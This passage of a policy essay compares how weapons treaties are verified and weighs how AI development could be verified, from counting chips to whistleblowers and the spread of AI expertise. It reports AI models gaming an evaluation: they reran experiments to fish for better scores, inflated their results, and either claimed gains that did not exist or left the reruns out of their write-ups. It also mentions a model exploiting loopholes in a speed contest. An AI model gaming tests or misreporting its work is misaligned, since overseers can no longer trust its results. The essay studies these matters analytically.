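The model assumes that a successful programme soon becomes known and that inspectors may catch an unsuccessful one. As an invented example, suppose the deal is worth 10, the weapon would bring a gain of 40, and a year of secret work costs 1. If that work has a 5% chance of success, inspectors need about a 5% chance of catching it. At a 10% chance of success they need 22%, and at 20% they need more than 60%. In this example, a more skilled cheat requires much closer monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman draw the same conclusion about states that are proficient in nuclear technology.

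However, in this model skill can prevent a deal only when inspections would also reveal useful secrets. If they revealed none, the two sides could always agree on enough inspections, no matter how quickly a cheat could build a weapon.

Iraq is an extreme example. Its Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. Anyone who questioned its staff about weapons might also learn how to reach him. The United States was then encouraging attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved that office or similarly sensitive places, such as his palaces.

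Coe and Vaynman did not test the model on the chemical or biological treaty, but its logic is easy to extend:

- **Nuclear.** Plants that make plutonium or enriched uranium are large, few and slow, and inspectors there see little else of military value. Work on the bomb itself is quick and small, and could take place at many military bases, where inspectors would see a great deal. The model therefore favours watching the material, as safeguards do.
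- **Chemical.** Most of the plants belong to civilian companies, so routine visits reveal few military secrets. Challenge inspections could reach military bases, but the host may cover sensitive equipment.
- **Biological, 1972.** Inspections would have exposed a very secretive Soviet state. A treaty without them makes sense only if cheating seemed hardly worthwhile, as American officials believed.
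- **Biological, 2001.** The United States wanted to protect its biodefence work, which fits the model. It also wanted to protect drug companies' secrets, which have much less to do with who would win a war.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is hard to fit to the model. The model assumes that both sides know how tempting it is to cheat, but the Soviet Union evidently found biological weapons far more attractive than the Americans thought.

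### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The chemical treaty shows that widespread expertise does not by itself rule out inspections. By 1993 most countries had trained chemists, yet governments agreed to open thousands of plants to inspection and to give inspectors a right to visit any site. Past programmes even suggest that the ability to make a working weapon had spread more easily in chemistry than in biology, so if widespread skill ruled out inspections, the chemical treaty's verification should have been at least as weak as the biological treaty's.

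The timing of the chemical talks also counts against the claim. The talks began in 1980, with Western governments insisting on compulsory inspections. Vaynman and Volpe describe how the Soviet Union accepted these in 1987, after which negotiators turned to the details of inspecting industry. Soviet policy had changed in those seven years, while the number of people who understood chemistry had certainly not fallen.

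Vaynman suggests in *Enemies in Agreement* that such moments matter because governments grow less sure of their old assumptions about a rival when its domestic politics become unsettled. Those that expected it to cheat may then risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring. This explanation fits the late 1980s, when Western officials were unsure what Mikhail Gorbachev intended. It fits the biological protocol less well, because Russia's politics were even more unsettled in the 1990s and the talks still failed.

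The Soviet Union refused inspections for biological weapons in 1972, and the United States refused them in 2001. Between those dates the Cold War ended, a large biotechnology industry grew up and many more people learned to manipulate germs. Governments also found out about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, which gave them more reason to want inspections. The later spread of skills cannot explain the earlier refusal. Expertise could still explain both refusals if biology had already passed some threshold by 1972, beyond which extra biologists made no difference. But chemistry had presumably passed a similar threshold by 1993, when states agreed to inspections for chemical weapons.

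Nuclear know-how spread after 1970, and gas centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier. Governments responded by tightening control over equipment and places. After India took plutonium from a supposedly civilian reactor for its first nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers agreed to limit sales of the most sensitive technology and to require safeguards on their exports. After inspectors discovered Iraq's hidden programme, the Additional Protocol gave them wider access. Inspectors therefore gained legal powers as experts became more common, and they still based their work on nuclear material. If safeguards had depended on experts being scarce, they should have weakened.

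| Explanation | Nuclear, 1968 | Biological, 1972 | Chemical, 1993 | Biological, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread skill prevents inspection | Fits | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Inspection needs a countable material | Fits | Fits | Fits in part | Fits |
| Ambiguous, widely used technology prevents it (Vaynman and Volpe) | Fits | Doubtful, as the industry was young | Fits if military concerns come first | Fits if commercial concerns come first |
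| Inspection must not reveal too much (Coe and Vaynman) | Fits | Fits if cheating seemed pointless | Fits | Fits for biodefence secrets |
| Governments insist on inspecting the weapons they value | Fits | Fits | Fits loosely | Fails |
| Inspection happens when the great powers accept it | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The last explanation fits every case, but it nearly restates the result, since a treaty is unlikely to have inspectors if its most powerful members refuse them, and it doesn't explain why they refused. The presence of a countable material explains the designs better than skill does, because it also explains what inspectors do once they arrive. But such a material cannot be essential to inspection, because chemical inspectors check many plants where the main question is what the equipment is making.

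### The best case for expertise

A more careful claim is that widespread skill makes verification harder but not impossible. It increases the number of sites that inspectors have to cover, as it has in the chemical industry. Skilled people can also get around a chokepoint, for example by making a monitored ingredient from other materials.

If so, expertise may have caused some of the effect that Vaynman and Volpe attribute to integration. Biology could not have become part of so many industries without many biologists. Treating integration as a rival explanation would then understate the effect of expertise.

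Coe and Vaynman's model may also understate the problem, because it treats the cost of running inspections as negligible compared with the cost of arming. That assumption is reasonable for a few hundred nuclear sites but more doubtful for biology. Coe and Vaynman accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal, though they suspect this is rare. Vaynman and Volpe think the inspectors alone would have made intrusive inspections of biology expensive, because so many scientific fields use biology.

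The United States objected to the biological protocol partly because suitable equipment was widespread, which is good evidence that the number of possible sites influenced the debate. But the objection was about equipment and referred only indirectly to the skill needed to use it. The United States also had its own secrets to protect, so the argument may have served partly to justify a decision it would have made anyway.

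Paris suggests that a biological weapons programme is easier to hide because a small amount of agent can kill so many people that the programme does not need a large staff or many buildings. On this view, the problem is how few experts a government needs. That is separate from the spread of expertise, since training another million biologists would not change the size of the smallest useful team. However, the Soviet programme employed some 60,000 people and still stayed largely hidden, so a small staff is not the only way to keep a programme secret.

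Expertise probably matters most to the search for undeclared work. An inspector weighing plutonium at a declared plant gets the same result whether the country has a hundred nuclear engineers or ten thousand, but has more reason to worry about a secret plant elsewhere if it has ten thousand.

### How little three treaties can prove

The comparisons can rule out the simple claim, because one field with both widespread skill and extensive inspections is enough to refute it. They are much less useful for showing what caused the differences. Even if each of the six conditions in the first table could take only two values, there would be 64 possible combinations, and there are only three treaties and one failed protocol to compare.

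The cases are also not independent. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW was modelled on the IAEA, so chemical negotiators could copy an existing inspectorate. They had also seen what happened to a biological treaty without one. Some of the difference between the 1972 biological treaty and the 1993 chemical treaty may be due to governments learning from experience.

Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies provide a broader test, but they assigned the scores themselves, and the biological case shows that much can depend on the cutoff date they choose. Even a well-documented agreement can support more than one explanation. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in the 1960s but limited missiles in 1972 under the SALT I agreement. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman, writing with Volpe, says that satellites mattered little and that Soviet missiles had become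 easier to tell from space rockets.

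## How concentrated frontier AI expertise is

Widespread skill makes verification harder mainly by adding to the places inspectors must cover. How far this applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on how many people can build such models. In early 2023 there cannot have been many. OpenAI had 375 employees that February, a month before it released GPT-4, and Anthropic had started the year with 85, according to The Information. Both counts include staff who did not build models, such as lawyers and recruiters.

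Both companies are now far bigger, and others have joined them. But most of the people they have hired since do not run the training of new models.

### Who counts as able to build one

Weapons experts fell into three groups: veterans, adjacent specialists and the parent profession. AI experts can be sorted the same way if each group is defined by something its members have visibly done.

Veterans have run a major part of a frontier training effort. They have chosen a model's size and training data, kept a training run going across thousands of chips when it began to fail, or designed post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful one. An outsider could confirm this from a model report that lists people by role, or from the employer's records.

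Adjacent specialists have done similar work on a smaller scale, or have contributed to a frontier effort without running any part of it. One might have trained a small language model at a university, and another might maintain the software that divides a training run among many chips. They could probably run part of a frontier effort after working in one for some months.

The parent profession consists of everyone who builds, adapts or studies machine-learning models for a living, including engineers who have never trained a large model, such as one who adjusts a bank's fraud detector.

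### What the numbers measure

Nobody publishes a count of any of these groups, so an estimate has to start from figures that companies released for other reasons.

Author lists show who received credit for a model, not how many people could run a training effort again somewhere else. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models names more than 3,000 people, while the Chinese company DeepSeek named about 200 on the paper describing its R1 model the same year. Google seems to have credited almost everyone who helped, and DeepSeek was a much smaller company, so the gap probably doesn't mean that Google needed fifteen times as many people to train a model.

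A company's headcount doesn't show how many frontier AI experts it has. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Even if nobody left after 2024, at least 82% of the staff had joined in the previous 21 months. The more than 4,000 newcomers were obviously not all experienced in frontier AI. Many work in sales, law or administration, and many of the technical ones must have learned on the job.

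The range for Anthropic's veterans comes from the same formula as the range for Soviet nuclear scientists. The workforce is the only reported figure in this table.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Share in technical jobs (assumed) | 40% | 60% |
| Share of those who help to build models (assumed) | 25% | 50% |
| People who help to build models | 530 | 1,590 |
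| Share of those who have run a major part (assumed) | 10% | 20% |
| Veterans | about 50 | about 320 |

The low case for the whole field counts three frontier companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The high case counts ten, adding Meta, xAI and the strongest Chinese developers. Both cases treat every company as if it were the same size as Anthropic. This is crude, since Google is far larger and DeepSeek far smaller, but the errors partly cancel out.

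| Group | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 3 × 53 ≈ 160 | 10 × 318 ≈ 3,200 |
| Adjacent specialists | 3 × 530, less the veterans ≈ 1,400 | 10 × 1,590, less the veterans, then doubled for people elsewhere ≈ 25,000 |
| Parent profession | About 54,000 | About 900,000 |

The low figure for the parent profession is based on submissions to NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, which received about 21,500 papers in 2025. If each paper had five authors and each author worked on two papers, about 54,000 people contributed. The high figure assumes that 3% of the roughly 30 million professional software developers work mainly on machine learning.

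The low estimate for adjacent specialists is almost certainly too low, because Google alone credited more than 3,000 people on one report. The high estimate for veterans is twenty times the low one. More careful calculation would not narrow that range much, because the count depends on how much of a training effort someone must have run to qualify, and only the companies know who did what. Including former employees would raise the count.

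### Compared with the weapons programmes

On these figures, AI has about as many veterans as a large weapons programme had. The core of each Soviet programme seems to have numbered in the low thousands, and South Africa's nuclear core about 100. The estimates for AI span a similar range, from 160 to 3,200.

The broader AI profession is large but probably smaller than biology's, judging by the number of biology degrees. So AI resembles the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons fields, in that a few people have done the work itself and a great many have trained in the subject. People who call AI expertise scarce are probably referring to the first group, and those who call it widespread are probably referring to the second.

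Two differences matter more than the totals. AI veterans mostly work for perhaps ten companies that compete openly to hire them, so outsiders can identify many of them without a defector's help. Specialists in adjacent fields can also become veterans quickly. Dennis put the apprenticeship for nuclear design at about ten years, whereas someone who joined Anthropic at the start of 2025 has already seen several generations of models, and most of the company's staff joined later.

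### What high pay proves

People often take the extraordinary pay of AI staff as a sign that there are very few of them. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company spends over $100,000 per person per month. The filing supports this figure, showing that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Dividing that by six months and by September's 5,300 staff gives about $99,000 per person per month, and the real average must have been higher because the company had fewer people in the spring.

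But this average includes receptionists and salespeople, and much of it is stock rather than salary. EconoTimes reports that stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from the year before, while cash pay rose by only $510 million. The average therefore depends heavily on the value of the company's shares.

Offers to individuals are a better guide to how scarce the expertise is, although the best-known figures come from interested parties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that Altman was exaggerating and that such offers were limited to a few leadership jobs.

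Even a genuine offer of that size does not prove that only a handful of people could do the job. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same six months. A researcher who made that spending 1% more productive would save the company about $89 million in half a year. With so much money at stake, small differences in skill are worth a lot, so a company could rationally pay an enormous sum for the best person available even if the hundredth best were nearly as good.

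### What spreads the skill and what holds it in

Skill spreads most directly when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and a researcher who moves remembers which experiments failed, which companies rarely publish. *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it was "highly dependent" on its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees. Most such filings include this sort of warning, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the risk is real. The Information's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that staff made rich by the share sale will leave. They could retire or start competitors.

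Skill can also grow without anyone moving from a leading company. In a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 people credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, so stricter visa rules or exit bans would not have kept them from gaining their skills. Only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The study covers one company and does not measure what people learned where they studied or worked.

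Published research helped DeepSeek too, and DeepSeek has published many of its own methods. It also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the leading models. An open-weight model is a little like a kit in a biology laboratory, because it lets people adapt a strong model without knowing how to train one. Specialists in adjacent fields can also practise on it. But the size of the gap is weak evidence of how many people can reach the frontier unaided, because a developer can train its model partly on a stronger model's answers and so catch up without solving all the same problems.

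Secrecy slows the spread of expertise. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, and most leading American companies now keep such details secret. This protects specific training methods better than general know-how, which employees take with them when they leave.

The greatest obstacle for outsiders is probably the cost of the computing power they need for practice. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one specialised AI chip). A university group with 3,000 GPU-hours could run many useful experiments, but it would have about a thousandth of what it needed to repeat that run. Some failures appear only at full scale, and nuclear designers said much the same of their tests. The analogy is limited because small training runs can predict a good deal about large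 ones, and because a failed run costs money but doesn't violate a treaty.

General knowledge of how to train large models spreads within a year or so, but experience of training the largest ones stays with the few organisations that can afford to do it. If the chips became much cheaper, or more companies bought them in quantity, the number of people with this experience could grow quickly, because specialists in related fields already exist.

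### When AI does the research

All these counts assume that people do the work, which is already less true than it was in 2025. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce, found that by August 2026 agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps) directed by staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

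Anthropic has changed whom it hires as a result, but it has not reduced its staff. Junior people's share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and about a third of machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the number of technical jobs still grew. People still have to direct the agents, and Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the new bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

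The shift away from hiring juniors could eventually make experienced staff scarcer, because companies that stop hiring beginners aren't training the next generation, though they may expect not to need one.

The share of work that still involves people does not show how many people a laboratory needs. Suppose 100 engineers used to make all of a laboratory's code changes, and each change took equal effort. If AI now makes 12% of the changes alone and the rest take as much work as before, 88 engineers are enough. If AI has also cut the human effort in each remaining change by three-quarters, 22 engineers are enough. People contribute to 88% of the changes in both cases.

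In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried to measure whether AI could do AI research without human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a better method of post-training. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could use the internet.

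On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and Sol had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. After allowing for both, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 had done the same kind of reruns, and its method brought no improvement, though it claimed one. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

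Newer models did better but did not solve the task. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had evidently memorised in training. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the same method but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. Their test used a single human method, chosen because it worked well, and most human researchers given the same brief would also fail to match it. But a company needs only some of its researchers to succeed, and neither model came close.

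Tests from November support the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours and powerful chips for their experiments, fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

AI does much better when a task is narrow and success is easy to score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Fable 5 beat the previous record, though it also exploited loopholes in the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna, a model OpenAI sells, from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training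 is part of what veterans do, but Sol had OpenAI's software and methods to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts none of the three models in the family at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

People who expect automation soon can reply that such tests go out of date almost at once. Altman expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Anthropic stated in June 2026 that an AI able to design its own successor without human help "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and that people already made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. The significance of that percentage depends heavily on which decisions are counted, since the few that people still make may be the ones that matter. Anthropic also has money at stake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that automating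 AI research is the core of the business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

The pace of improvement is a better reason to expect change than any company's forecast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the 20 November update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. The evidence so far suggests that AI does most of the labour of AI research at the leading companies while people still supply much of the judgement, but it gives little reason to be confident that this will remain true for even two more years.

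### Fewer people to ask

Automation would reduce the number of people each training effort needs, but it would also let more people start one, because a model that can diagnose a failing training run supplies the experience that specialists in adjacent fields lack. Access to a strong model and enough chips would then limit who could build frontier AI far more than people's own training or experience would.

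Both changes would hurt people-based verification. A larger pool of capable people would make any list of them less useful, as Iraq's long lists were. A smaller team would leave fewer insiders who could reveal a violation. If each insider has the same chance of coming forward in a given year, and they decide independently, then:

*chance that at least one comes forward = 1 − (1 − chance for each insider)^number of insiders*

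| People who know of the violation | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

The percentages for each insider are invented, and even the lower one would be too high in a police state. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet Pasechnik defected only after about fifteen years. Staff at a Californian company have much less to fear, so each of them could be more likely to come forward. But in any country, a project that shrank from 500 people to ten would lose most of its potential witnesses, and its managers could choose the ten for their loyalty.

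One advantage of a small team is that inspectors could interview everyone on it. But the ten people in an automated project might not know enough to answer the inspectors' questions. If agents ran the experiments and nobody read most of the output, even honest staff might be unable to explain how a model had acquired some ability.

The agents' own records could fill part of that gap. Epoch AI's researchers read the transcripts of both models' work and found that the models had inflated their results. The transcripts gave a more honest account than the finished write-ups, and such records can be far more complete than an engineer's memory of the same work. But the company keeps the transcripts and can delete or edit them before an inspector arrives.

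## Which verification designs are proposed for AI agreements

No treaty gives international inspectors the right to see an AI company's transcripts or anything else it holds, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors could check. Most of their ideas have a precedent in one of the weapons treaties. Some proposals would have inspectors count computer chips, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, or visit declared sites, as the OPCW does. The AI agreements governments have made so far are closer to the biological weapons ban, because nobody checks whether governments keep their promises.

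### Counting chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that thinks AI much cleverer than people could wipe out humanity, has drafted a complete treaty to prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI work, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban new training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

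Anyone with more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI work), or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Their figures imply that each chip does about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so it is easy to work out how many chips a faster run would need:

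*chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds)*

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run at the upper limit would take:

*10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 130 chips*

| Size of training run | Time on 16 chips | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (monitoring begins) | 7.3 days | 2 |
| 10^24 operations (the ban begins) | 2 years | 130 |
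| 10^25 operations | 20 years | 1,300 |

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful models of that time at about 10^25 operations.

130 chips would cost about $4 million at 2025 prices and would be hard for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to spot and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer this to searching for secret data centres. Tracking is plausible because Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them.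 However, China is building its own supply chain.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can read their serial numbers, whereas some plutonium gets stuck in a plant's pipes. But there are many chips to track, and Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. If a register of two million chips missed one in every thousand, 2,000 would be unaccounted for, enough for 15 banned runs at once.

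Once inspectors have found the chips, they must also establish what the declared ones are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest a balance of chip-hours, in which a data centre's operator shows that too few hours are unexplained for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a run at the upper limit would use about 281,000 of them, or 1.3%. If power meters were wrong by 2%, inspectors could miss the run, just as they can miss a bomb's worth of plutonium when they check the accounts of a large reprocessing plant.

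### Where chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium has peaceful uses, but only a few specialised plants handle it. AI chips are routinely used to answer questions and write code for ordinary customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish this work from training a new model. One method relies on chips exchanging far more data when training a model than when running one. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. This would hinder a very large training run, but not one just above the draft treaty's limit, which a single group of 128 could reach in about 91 days.

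The distinction between training and running models has also become less useful. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues could assume that running existing models did not obviously advance AI research much. By late 2026, AI was doing most of the work of AI research at the leading companies. A halt would now have to restrict what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues had warned that such restrictions would be much harder to verify than a limit on training.

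Gains in training efficiency are a worse problem. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year. If 130 chips could train a certain model in 90 days this year, about 43 could do it next year and 15 the year after, which is too few to have to be declared. The IAEA has never had to cut its figure for a bomb's worth of plutonium in this way. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, as well as the design of better AI chips. The American planners of 1946, by contrast, wanted to control uranium partly so that they could leave research alone.

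Finally, a trained model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the draft's upper limit, and many of them were free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall these models, and propose only to forbid further training that uses more than 10^23 operations. But 16 chips, which anyone could keep without monitoring, could perform that many operations in 73 days.

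### Declared data centres and site visits

The draft treaty's rules for declared sites resemble those for chemical plants, but its inspectors would have continuous access, whereas chemical inspectors visit most plants rarely and briefly. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip factories and to the offices of AI developers, where they could interview staff and audit training records.

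The nearest equivalent to taking a chemical sample is to repeat part of a declared training run and check whether the result matches. Inspectors would need the company's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets, and a computer that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues propose up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Inspectors would get in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, compared with about five days under the chemical treaty. But the decision would require consensus in an executive council whose first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. *Article X*, a version of the same provisions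 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires only a majority, but either country could still block an inspection if the council had just those two members.

### Promises without inspectors

On 9 November 2026 France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine of each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

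The developers promised to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to be able to shut a model down. Signatories also agreed to share information on serious incidents. The declaration provides for no inspections and sets no common limits on risk. The French and Dutch texts include verification among the matters needing urgent results, but the Canadian text omits the word. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

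The Paris Call has one provision that the biological treaty lacks. Governments promised confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. If they keep that promise, an employee who knows of a violation will at least have somewhere to report it.

In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

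The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed mainly to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. But their governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each government would choose what to report through it.

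After the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Counting chips would not help verify the agreement, because the evidence would be in military logs and officers' memories. Neither government is likely to let the other see the logs or question the officers.

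### Asking the people who do the work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give people a larger role in verification than any of the weapons treaties do. They describe six ways to check large-scale AI work (thousands of chips used for months) and argue that each could eventually be enough on its own.

| Method | What it would involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
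| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Requires chips that every side trusts |
| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate how much work the chips have done | Imprecise, with technical problems still to solve |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
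| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Hard for other countries to check |

The technical methods need years of research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until that research is done. They call for pilot programmes to test these methods. The methods that rely on people need no new technology, so governments in a hurry would probably have to start with those. Nuclear safeguards developed in the opposite order, with inspectors measuring material for decades before they got wider access to information about research.

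In a whistleblower programme, a company could declare its large training runs, and inspectors could show parts of the declaration to its staff in confidence. An engineer who had worked on an undeclared run could then notice that it was missing. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, so that a government could not stop reports just by blocking calls and messages. Rewards may help. Wasil and colleagues cite an American programme that pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and paid three of them $83 million in one case. But American law protected those three people, and they were reporting a bank, not their own government.

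Interviews differ because a person may reveal something without meaning to. If 300 people have to tell the same false story, 44,850 pairs of accounts might conflict, compared with only 105 pairs for 15 people. The smaller group would also be much easier to rehearse. Insiders could also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

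Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective", while Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these methods unclear. The record in Iraq fits the second view better, since frightened witnesses there could not convince anyone even when they told the truth.

### A large project and a small one

A small project requires fewer interviews, but it also has fewer people who might reveal a violation. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 95% for a project with 300 insiders (about as many as the 287 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4) and 14% for one with 15. Each of the 15 would need about an 18% chance of exposing the violation to match the larger project's 95%.

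Under a coercive state, however, people don't decide independently, because they all fear the same police. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government can frighten everyone into silence, and that otherwise each insider has a 2% chance of talking. Each insider's average chance of talking is still 1%, but the chance that at least one talks can't exceed 50%, however many insiders there are.

| | 300 insiders | 15 insiders |
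|---|---|---|
| Interview days a year, at one day per person | 300 | 15 |
| Chance of exposure if people decide independently | 95% | 14% |
| Chance of exposure if fear may silence everyone | 50% | 13% |

Adding more people cannot raise the chance that someone talks above 50%, because in half the cases nobody will talk however many know. The probabilities are invented, but any fear that the whole staff shares will limit the chance in the same way. A government planning to cheat could also both keep the team small and choose people with families it could threaten. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and a small organisation as the obvious ways to defeat whistleblowers.

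Automation makes it more practical to violate an agreement with a small team, which leaves fewer people who might reveal the violation. Baker and colleagues respond that people would probably still lead the organisation, build and maintain its data centres and oversee its models. They also suggest that a treaty could require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behaviour, but they would be another person who might reveal the violation.

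### Interviewing researchers under a treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose needs people-based verification more than most proposals do, because it bans research that might require only a few people and ordinary computers. A domestic agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in related fields and penalise banned work. The United States and China would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

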